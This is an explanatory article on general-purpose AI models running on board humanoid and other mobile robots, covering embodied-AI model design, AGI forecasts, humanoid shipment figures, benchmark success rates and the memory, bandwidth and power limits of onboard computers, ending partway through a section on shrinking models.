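# General-purpose AI on board mobile robots, and how it could be regulated

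## What is a robot with general-purpose AI on board?

A robot with general-purpose AI on board is a mobile machine that carries a computer running an AI model fit for many different tasks. The best-known examples are humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, but similar software can also control four-legged robots, wheeled machines with arms, and drones. Such robots exist today, mostly in trials, and their onboard models are far smaller than the leading AI systems, which run in data centres. It is an open question whether AI that matches people across most mental work could one day run inside a robot, and some proposals for regulating robots depend on the answer.

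### From the factory arm to embodied AI

Most factory robots work differently. An engineer programs an arm to follow a fixed sequence of movements, such as swinging to the conveyor, closing the gripper, lifting, turning and releasing. The arm then repeats that sequence precisely all day. If a part is ten centimetres out of place, the gripper misses it, unless the engineer foresaw the problem and added a camera and a routine to deal with it.

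A person might tell a kitchen robot to put the cup in the sink when nobody has entered the position of either. The software has to turn the speech into text, find the cup in the camera image, choose a grip, steer the arm around obstacles such as a kettle and keep correcting the movement as the hand gets closer. Makers already advertise robots for this kind of work. At a robot fair in Beijing in August 2026, the Chinese company X-Humanoid showed its Tien Kung 3.0 humanoid checking high-voltage cabinets for faults. A company representative said its robots can read a work order, interpret the task and find their own way through a complex site, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). This is the company's own account, and trade fairs show robots at their best.

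This is usually called embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it where classical robotics overlaps with AI agents. It has a body, like an industrial arm, but more autonomy, and it can reason about a request as a chatbot can. The term includes humanoids, self-driving cars, delivery robots, security patrol robots and robots that look after people in care homes. Perlo and colleagues concede that it is partly a marketing label that sets recent products apart from decades of ordinary robotics.

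### The models inside

An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. A computer sets these numbers during training, rather than a programmer writing them by hand. It runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the model means using the trained parameters to compute an output from new input. Training a leading model occupies a data centre for weeks or months, but running a small one takes so much less computation that a computer in a robot's chest can do it.

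Running a model does not ordinarily change its parameters, so a robot that drops a plate does not become more careful unless its developer collects the recording and trains the model again. Engineers would like models that keep learning while in use. In a January 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis, a founder of the laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, said that nobody had yet worked out how to do this (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*).

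A general-purpose model is one that people can put to many tasks it was not separately built for. The language models behind chatbots are the familiar case, and roboticists have borrowed heavily from them. A language model cuts text into short pieces, or tokens, and predicts which token comes next. A vision-language-action model (VLA) applies the same method to movement, as Perlo and colleagues explain. Its input is a string of tokens that stand for patches of the camera image and for the words of the instruction, and the tokens it predicts stand for motions, such as moving the wrist slightly forward. The robot makes the motion, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again, several times a second or faster. (Some newer VLAs drop the motion tokens and generate a short stretch of smooth movement directly.)

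An embodied reasoning model interprets the scene and plans the steps of the task, such as moving the kettle, picking up the cup and carrying it to the sink. A VLA or another controller then produces the movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER is an embodied reasoning model, and the chipmaker Nvidia's Isaac GR00T N1 is a VLA.

Both depend on training data that is hard to come by. The internet holds vast amounts of text but few records of how a hand moves when it opens a jar. Developers therefore pool their datasets, pay people to steer robots through chores, and train in simulation. However, a model that performs well in a virtual kitchen may fail in a real one, where the floor is slippery and the light is bad. Roboticists call this problem the reality gap.

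The developer of a trained model can keep its parameters, also called weights, private or publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People who download the model can usually also train it further, and the developer cannot recall their copies. Perlo and colleagues expect open-source releases from companies such as Physical Intelligence, an American robot-AI firm, and Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, to speed up technical progress.

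Where the model runs is separate from who holds its parameters. With a cloud model, the robot sends its camera images over a network to a data centre and gets back a plan or a command. The data centre can hold a much larger model than any robot could, but the reply takes time and the connection can drop, which is a problem when the robot has to react quickly to keep its balance. An on-board model runs on a computer inside the robot. It can work without a network, for example in a basement or a field, but it is limited to the memory, battery and cooling that fit in the robot's body. Designers can also split the work, with planning in the cloud and movement control on board.

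### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental tasks people can do. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd traces the term to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who introduced it around 2007 to contrast it with "narrow" AI such as a chess program. People disagree about how much of the human range a system must cover, and forecasts of AGI vary with the definition used.

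Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind and now its chief AGI scientist, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers all of human cognition, including the ability to devise a scientific theory or compose a symphony. Legg had already described a practical test in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. The machine first takes a broad range of cognitive tests on which human performance is known. If it passes, people look for any mental task on which it still does worse than a person. If they make a real effort and find none, Legg would call the machine an AGI.

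In December 2025 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent and expected full AGI to follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He kept to the 50 per cent until at least September 2026, but moved his forecast forward on 25 November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) noted the change because he had held to roughly the same date for nearly two decades.

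Hassabis requires more of an AGI. In the January interview, he told Kantrowitz that it must show all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the rarest, such as coming up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or founding a new style of art. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has since proposed, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

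Even so, Hassabis's forecast for AGI has shortened quickly. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), his forecast was five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. In October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. His idea of AGI seems close to Legg's full AGI, but Legg's remarks in December 2025 would put full AGI in the early 2030s. Their forecasts therefore differ by some years, even allowing for their different definitions.

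The most important part of Hassabis's January definition for robots is physical intelligence, meaning the control that athletes have over their bodies. He said that robotics was still "way off" that level. Legg's definition doesn't include physical intelligence, so a system could meet it and be unable to tie a shoelace. A robot with such a system on board would still need a VLA or some other controller to move its hands. The October reports of Hassabis's shorter forecast describe AGI in terms of cognition alone, so it is not clear whether he now also expects robots to reach human dexterity by 2029.

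These are the views of two people at one company that develops AI. Tom's Guide adds that Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take the subject seriously. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, cited surveys of AI researchers that pointed to a later arrival, and it found no expert consensus on timing.

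### What robots carry today

No robot carries AGI today. A few executives at Nvidia and OpenAI claimed in 2026 that AGI already exists, but Legg called that premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Todd considers current AI impressively general but not yet AGI.

The argument resumed in November 2026, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot can match what an eight-year-old does without any training (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). LeCun's examples show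 how far physical skill lags behind mathematics, though they do not settle what superintelligence means. Even if Musk is right, the systems he had in mind run in data centres, not on board robots.

Three claims about AI in robots are easily confused. The first, that small models steer robots now, is a fact about existing machines that anyone with the robot can check. The second, that small models keep improving, is a trend that people can measure up to the present but only project beyond it. The third, that AGI might one day fit in a robot, is a conjecture, because somebody would first have to build AGI and then shrink it enough to run on a battery-powered body without losing its generality. A video of a humanoid folding laundry supports the first claim but provides very little evidence about AGI. Vermeer and colleagues think it plausible that someone could create a generally capable, AGI-enabled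 robot in the near future, but they grant that many problems remain in making even today's robot models practical.

### How many humanoids there are

Analysts disagree about the number of humanoids, largely because they count different things. The research firm Omdia estimated that roughly 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a slightly higher total, so about 15,000 is a reasonable round estimate.

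The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's international association, counted only about 7,000 humanoid robots in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), but it included only full-size machines, over 140 centimetres tall, for commercial and professional use. At the high end of the estimates, the firm Interact Analysis put production at more than 20,000, ten times the figure for 2024. *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026), in Wiley Industry News, reported that the firm found only about 10 per cent of them in real-world use, mainly in small pilot projects.

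Many of the 7,000 humanoid robots the federation counted were not doing productive work either. Their buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted them to generate training data, the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). Carmakers were among the keenest early customers, but they had at most a few dozen in a plant.

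Output has since jumped. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make more than 100,000 over the whole year, according to Wei Wei, an industry ministry official quoted in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (China Economic Net, 2026) reported that a Chinese industry body also put shipments for the half-year at over 40,000, which it estimated was 97 per cent of the world total. If that share is right, manufacturers shipped about twice as many humanoids in six months as even Interact Analysis counted for all of 2025. Bank of America's analysts project 1.2 million shipments by 2030, but they estimated 90,000 worldwide for 2026, and China alone now expects to make more than that.

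Humanoids remain a small part of robotics. About five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The humanoid totals also include robots whether or not they have a capable general-purpose model on board. The federation says most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely.

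The size of the model matters to regulators, as does the number of robots. Several AI laws identify the most powerful models by how much computation was used to train them, and a model small enough to fit in a robot can fall below that threshold. Once the model runs on board, its developer may also have no server through which to detect misuse or shut the model off. On-board computing is also one of the factors in the catastrophe that Vermeer and colleagues fear.

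## What can such robots do today, and where does their AI run?

Robots with general-purpose models can now sort parcels for a full working shift and fill trays with car parts. In homes they have never entered, they finish a chore a little more than half the time. Where the AI runs depends on the developer. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, has shown robots that do all their AI computing on board, while Google DeepMind's strongest robot model runs in data centres.

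### How an instruction becomes a movement

In July 2026 Google DeepMind told an Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the bin (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

Such robots usually run the embodied reasoning model fairly slowly and the VLA much faster. A low-level controller beneath both keeps the robot from falling over.

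In Google's version, the planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2. It receives the request and live video, works out the steps (walk to the table, pick up the can, carry it to the shelf) and passes them to the VLA, Gemini Robotics 2. While the robot moves, the planner checks the video for signs that the step has worked and can tell the VLA to try again if the can slips.

The planner often gets that check wrong. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports a test in which it had to judge from video how much of a task was complete, choosing from five bands between 0–20 and 80–100 per cent. It picked the right band 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing at random. In another test, it had to identify when an important event occurred, such as the point to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3 per cent, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average,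 which could be long enough to overfill a cup.

According to Figure's *Helix*, the first version of the company's system, from 2025, had a planner that updated seven to nine times a second and a movement model that updated 200 times a second. Its successor, Helix 02, added a small network for balance that sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. The table also gives the size of each level, using the 2025 version for the planner and the movement model.

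| Level | Updates per second at Figure | Parameters at Figure | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 7–9 | 7 billion | On board at Figure; Google offers ER 2 as an online service |
| Movement model (VLA) | 200 | 80 million | On board at Figure and in Google's On-Device 2; in the cloud for Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
| Balance controller | 1,000 | 10 million | On board |

The speeds differ because a robot that has started to tip over cannot wait a seventh of a second for its next command, while a plan to fetch a watering can remains valid for much longer. The planner also needs far more parameters because it has to connect words with objects. For example, when someone asked a Helix robot for "the desert item", it picked up a toy cactus.

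Figure's planner compresses the scene and the request into a string of numbers, rather than a written instruction, and stores them in memory shared with the movement model. The movement model reads the latest version every time it computes a motion. That version is always slightly out of date, so Figure built the same delay into the training. The hand can therefore adjust to an object that shifts before the planner finishes its next update.

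Figure trained the balance network in simulation, giving it more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion to imitate. The training ran in more than 200,000 virtual environments in parallel, with varied conditions so that the skill would carry over to real robots. The network replaced more than 109,000 lines of hand-written code.

A designer who wants to move part of this to the cloud will naturally start with the planner, because it is the largest part and can best tolerate delay. If the connection drops, a robot built that way can still stand and finish a movement, but it loses access to the model that decides what to do next.

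### Google DeepMind's three robot models

Google's earlier robot models mainly controlled a humanoid's upper body for work at a table, while Gemini Robotics 2 controls the whole robot. Its success rates in Google's own charts range from 32 to 92 per cent, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
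| Apollo 2, SharpaWave five-fingered hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92 |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44 |
| | Closing a ziplock bag | 40 |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36 |
| | Using a dustpan | 32 |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3 |
| | Picking up from a table | 68.4 |
| | Picking up from the floor | 45.7 |
| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6 |
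| | Sorting various tools into kits | 78.9 |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2 |

The same trained model drove all three set-ups, so the differences in results come from the tasks and the hardware. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up the thread first, which may be why the robot succeeded at it so much less often than at unscrewing one. Picking things up from the floor also requires the robot to crouch. The simple gripper did better overall than the five-fingered hand, but Google gave them different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

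Google also released a smaller VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, that runs on the robot's own computer. Engineers tested it on two robots that were used only in the last stage of its training, a low-cost SO101 set-up and a Dexmate machine. As they added training data from each robot, the success rate rose from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent on the SO101 and from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent on the Dexmate, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). The previous on-device model reached 6.7 and 33.3 per cent respectively.

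These are good results for a small model, but they come from robots it had been trained on. According to Parada, training it for a new two-armed robot takes a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The model card, the document in which a developer sets out what a model is for and where it fails, states that the model generalises poorly to tasks unlike those in its training. It also states that the model has trouble with robots that have many joints, which would include humanoids with five-fingered hands.

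Google DeepMind evaluated On-Device 2 mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and it says the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control are outside the model's current scope. The company advises developers to add a reasoning model above On-Device 2 and a balance controller below it. The larger model performed the watering-can errand, so the errand is not evidence of what On-Device 2 could do.

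Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November 2026. Apollo 2 robots running it worked on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, with 96 per cent success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). A reasoning model tracked the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands, and the robots corrected mistakes without human help, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

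The robot is much closer to being useful if the 96 per cent refers to whole trays than if it refers to single brackets. At 96 per cent per bracket, a tray of ten would come out right only about two times in three. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, expects the last four percentage points to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada, who heads the robotics work there, added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in a particular job and the ability to do many jobs.

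The Mercedes-Benz robots were at the accurate end of that trade-off. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models had improved greatly in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they were moved to the factory.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, and UA.News notes that this delays the robot's commands. Google's best factory result, the 96 per cent, therefore did not come from an on-board model. A smaller model might do nearly as well on a job this narrow, since Google describes On-Device 2 as competitive with its larger models on tasks that resemble the training data.

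### What robots do without the cloud

Figure has made the strongest public claims for on-board AI. On 13 May 2026 its robots ran Helix 02 for eight hours at a parcel conveyor. Each robot had to find a package's barcode, pick the package up and place it barcode down on the belt. They averaged about three seconds a package, roughly a person's pace, and all the AI computing took place inside the robots, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). The robots used a network, though, to coordinate with one another and keep the belt running.

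At that pace, one position at the belt would handle about 9,600 packages in a shift. However, Figure's claim was about speed and endurance, not how many packages landed the wrong way up.

Figure's best-known household demonstration has the same problem. In January 2026 a Helix 02 robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, performing 61 actions in four minutes. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. But The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave no error rate, did not disclose how many attempts the video took, and used plastic dishes. The number of attempts matters because even a low error rate adds up over a long sequence. A robot that performed each action correctly 99 per cent of the time, and could not recover from a mistake, would complete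 all 61 only about 54 per cent of the time.

Figure did publish a success rate in September 2026 for a newer model, Helix 2.5. It sent robots running the model into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, fold towels and put them away, and make beds. The robots had trained for these chores elsewhere but had no data from these homes, and Figure did not adjust the model between homes. They completed 56 per cent of the trials, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

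An otherwise similar model that had not first trained on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour scored 9 per cent. Figure held the task-specific training constant, so most of Helix 2.5's gain came from the general data on human behaviour. Earlier versions of Helix ran on board, but it is not clear whether Helix 2.5 did so in these homes.

In January 2026, Spirit v1.5, a VLA from China's Spirit AI, succeeded in 50.33 per cent of attempts across 30 everyday tasks on RoboChallenge, a platform that tests competing models on real robots. It was the only model above 50 per cent at the time, ahead of Physical Intelligence's pi0.5, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). Spirit AI has released the model openly, but it is again unclear where the model ran.

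None of these results gives a success rate for a mobile robot whose AI is known to run on board. Figure's parcel and dishwasher demonstrations ran on board, but no success rates were given. The home trials and the RoboChallenge score include success rates, but it is unclear where the computing took place. Google's On-Device 2 runs on board and has success rates, but only for stationary arms.

The percentages are also a poor basis for ranking these systems, because they did different tasks on different robots, and small changes in the surroundings can matter a lot. A Fauna Robotics robot could walk on almost every surface but had trouble with one very high-friction carpet. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* uses this example to explain why benchmarks for robots reveal less than benchmarks for chatbots.

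Robots in paid work have operated in more controlled surroundings. An earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, over about 1,250 operating hours in 2025, or about 72 an hour. BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions for the pilot. Figure's rival 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid that will arrive with basic autonomy. Owners can book a remote human expert for chores it can't do, according to Market Business News, so the robot will need a connection for those chores.

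### General language models at the controls

Some engineers have tried using a leading language model to control a robot directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was surprisingly good at this. Users had it slice cucumbers and paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. It briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. But it paused for seconds at a time between movements, and it is far too large to run on board a robot, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

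The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine such models in November 2026 on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it upright. The firm gave each model five practice runs per task, let it save notes from them, and then tested it in rooms with a new layout and different lighting.

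In Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten household and industrial tasks. It got perfect scores on tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor, and on steering through a warehouse, where every other model also got a perfect score. Those four tasks seem to account for 40 of its 61 successes, which would leave 21 successes in 60 attempts at the other six.

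The models were weakest at handling objects. None of the nine got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine, including Astra, broke a dish at least once although the testers had told them it was fragile.

Part of the problem is how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. The group Robocurve tested a change to this connection with physical arms that had to stand three bottles upright. It let Astra adjust movement speeds and send several commands at once, without waiting for a new response each time. With the same AI model, successes rose from five in ten to ten in ten, and the median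 time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Four minutes is still very slow for three bottles, and each attempt cost $12.72 in AI processing.

Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark whose first results came out on 28 November, gives a clearer measure of how much difficulty a body adds. It tested nine models on 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. When the models controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs. None of the models finished any job when controlling a simulated Astribot S1, which has two arms and a realistically limited reach, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. On short, separate tasks with the scene already prepared, Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80.

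None of these language models could run inside a humanoid today, so the tests are weak evidence of what a disconnected robot can do. The models are more likely to serve as remote planners. According to the research group Epoch AI, Elon Musk has described Grok, his AI company's model, as the future coordinating layer for Tesla's Optimus robots. Remote planning would still involve a delay. *Robot-Use Agents* explains that this delay comes partly from the network and partly from the time the model takes to compute each answer, and a faster connection would shorten only the network part.

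### Will hands hold humanoids back?

In 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a lack of dexterity and touch would hold humanoids back. Screwing in a light bulb shows why this is plausible. A camera can locate the bulb, but it cannot directly measure how hard the fingers are squeezing or whether the thread has caught, and the hand often blocks the view at the moment of contact. People do this largely by feel, and a model trained only on video and recorded movements has very little data from which to learn to do the same.

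Brooks has also been doubtful about using language models as robot brains. The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* excerpts an article by Samuel Greengard in which Brooks said, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way."

The best evidence against the argument about touch comes from a roboticist who tried to devise tasks that existing methods could not do. He included inserting a key and spreading peanut butter because he expected both to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, using a model that learned from recordings of an operator steering the robot through the task hundreds of times. "I wildly underestimated what's possible", he said of cameras and simple grippers in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

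That shows such tasks can be done without touch, which defeats the strong version of the objection. It is weaker evidence against the claim that hands will stay unreliable. In July the five-fingered Apollo 2 failed more often than it succeeded at four of its five listed tasks, and in November the simulated G1 could cross a warehouse perfectly but could not load a washing machine. The G1 test is weaker evidence of unreliability than the Apollo 2 results, because its models had no specialised training in using a hand.

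Dexterity is improving quickly, though. Google reported success rates for Gemini Robotics 2.5 that were 30 to 100 per cent higher than its predecessor's, depending on the task, and Apollo 2 can now tie a bow in a ribbon. Even the largest of those gains would raise July's 32 per cent success rate with the dustpan only to 64 per cent, so the robot would still fail about one time in three.

Developers are also adding touch, the sense that Brooks considered missing. The fingertips of Figure's newest robot can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip, and cameras in its palms cover what the head camera cannot see. In Figure's videos, the robot takes a single pill from a box and pushes exactly five millilitres from a syringe. Infobae reports that Google's training now includes touch too, with a dataset of 5,000 hours of manipulation. These efforts suggest that Brooks identified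 a real weakness, but one that engineers can work on.

Brooks's remark about language was partly right. On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra did very well at tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but badly at precise handling. The specialised models showed the opposite pattern. The rise from 9 to 56 per cent in Figure's home trials also came from data on human behaviour rather than from a better language model. But a robot still needs to understand requests to be useful, and Figure built its first planner on an open-weight model trained on images and text from the internet.

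Weak hands limit a robot less than the household videos might suggest. Much work needs only a gripper, or no grip at all. Whenever a model in the Artificial Analysis test put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms and never closed its fingers.

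## How capable a model can a robot carry?

The most powerful computer Nvidia sells for robots can hold a model of at most about 250 billion parameters, and it would run an ordinary model of that size at only about two tokens a second. Robots therefore carry much smaller models, or models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time. But small models are improving quickly, so the same amount of memory holds a more capable model each year.

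### Memory and bandwidth

The computer is the Jetson T5000, a module of about 10 by 9 centimetres from the Jetson Thor series. Nvidia says that robot makers such as 1X and Boston Dynamics build on the series. Nvidia's T5000 datasheet lists 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory, a memory bandwidth of 273 GB a second and a power draw of 40 to 130 watts. Memory, bandwidth and power each limit the model in a different way.

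The model has to fit in memory. Its weights take up this much space:

*weight memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Models on small computers are often stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 GB of memory. The operating system, the camera images and the model's intermediate results also take up memory.

Bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read from memory, and it limits the model's speed. To generate one token, the computer has to read every parameter that the model uses for that token. It then has to read them again for the next one. For a single user, this sets a ceiling:

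*most tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The table gives the results of both formulas for the T5000, with every model stored at 4 bits per parameter.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Weight memory | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 4 GB | 68 |
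| Dense, 70 billion | 70 billion | 35 GB | 8 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 120 billion | 5 billion | 60 GB | 109 |
| Any type, 1 trillion | – | 500 GB | Does not fit |

At 8 tokens a second, a plan of 100 tokens takes nearly 13 seconds. The trillion-parameter model needs almost four times the T5000's 128 GB of memory. Fitting it in would require storing each parameter in about one bit, which would leave no room for anything else.

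### Why the advertised speeds are higher

Nvidia reports 150.8 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The hardware review site ServeTheHome measured 149.1 in *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Hands-on Blackwell for Robotics* (2025). Both figures are more than twice the ceiling of 68 tokens a second.

The difference comes from batching. Nvidia's test let the computer work on up to eight requests at once. In each pass, the computer reads each weight once and uses it for all the requests in the batch, so one pass can produce eight tokens instead of one. If eight requests shared the 150 tokens a second equally, each would get about 19.

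Batching, or processing several requests together, adds little time. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports that Nvidia's VLA GR00T N1.5 took 62.8 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor to answer one request and 90.8 milliseconds to answer twenty. This helps a server with many users. A robot could use batching to compare several possible movements, but it would not get any single answer sooner.

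Speculative decoding speeds up generation even for a single user. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the guesses are right, one reading of the weights yields several tokens. Nvidia expected this and 4-bit arithmetic together to double the Thor's speed, so actual speeds may exceed the ceilings in the table.

### What the limits mean for movement

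Robots need some of their models' outputs very quickly. A robot that makes 20 movements a second, for example, has 50 milliseconds for each. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (Waseem and Hassan, 2026) measured seven VLAs on four types of hardware, including a Jetson Thor. One of them, OpenVLA, has about 7 billion parameters and generates one movement at a time as seven tokens. On the Thor, it took 419 milliseconds per movement with 16-bit weights and 158 with 4-bit weights.

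Better software could not close that gap with 4-bit weights, because reading 3.5 GB of weights on each of seven passes takes a total of 90 milliseconds at 273 GB a second.

OpenVLA-OFT is about the same size but is fast enough because of its different design. It produces eight movements in a single pass, and the robot carries out some of them while the computer works on the next batch. This raises the time allowed for each pass to 150 milliseconds, and the model needed only 91 with 8-bit numbers. But the later movements in each batch are based on an older camera image, so if someone moves the cup in the meantime, the hand keeps going to the cup's old position.

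Fast control needs an even smaller model. Figure's movement model updates 200 times a second, which leaves five milliseconds for each update. In that time a T5000 can read about 1.4 GB from memory, enough for roughly 700 million parameters at 16 bits. Figure's model has 80 million.

Chipmakers tend to advertise arithmetic speed, but a robot is often limited by how fast its chip can read the model's weights from memory. When a VLA generates movements on a Jetson, it performs only 20 to 150 operations for each byte of weights it reads, according to *VLA-HWBench* (2026). In the time it takes to read that byte, the chip could perform about 1,900 operations using 8-bit numbers, so most of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) found that the Thor has five times the computing power of its predecessor, the Orin, but ran a VLA that reasons in words only 1.4 times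 as fast.

The Jetson's bandwidth is low because its memory is designed to save power. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) gives the Jetson's bandwidth as roughly 270 GB a second, compared with about 1,000 for the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and 8,000 for the B100, a data-centre chip.

Tesla finished designing its own AI5 chip in April 2026, and Elon Musk said it would go first into Optimus robots and supercomputer clusters. TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla's powerful new AI5 chip* (2026) reports his claim that one AI5 has five times the useful computing power of two of the previous chips. How large a model Optimus could run also depends on the chip's memory, so it can't be worked out from this figure alone.

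### Power and heat

The T5000's owner can set its power limit from 40 to 130 watts, and a lower limit generally slows its computing. ServeTheHome found that the developer kit drew well over 100 watts at its peak and warned that this would matter in a battery-powered robot.

Suppose a humanoid has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, and its motors and sensors draw 400 watts on average. These are illustrative round numbers, not a particular robot's specifications. If the computer drew 40 watts, the robot would run for about four and a half hours. If the computer drew 130 watts, the robot would run for about three hours and 45 minutes, and the motors and sensors would still use most of the energy.

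Nearly all the electricity the computer uses turns into heat, which has to escape from a closed body that also contains warm motors and a battery. This is one reason a robot maker can't simply install a data-centre chip. The accelerators in Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues' *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) drew between 145 and 1,000 watts. Even if the robot could keep a 1,000-watt chip cool, the chip would drain the same battery in under an hour and a half.

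### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits per parameter, which allows 65,536 values, while 4 bits allow only 16 values. Quantising a 70-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4 shrinks it from 140 GB, which is too much for the T5000, to 35 GB. It also raises the speed ceiling fourfold, but OpenVLA ran only about 2.7 times faster on the Thor because running a model involves more than reading its weights.

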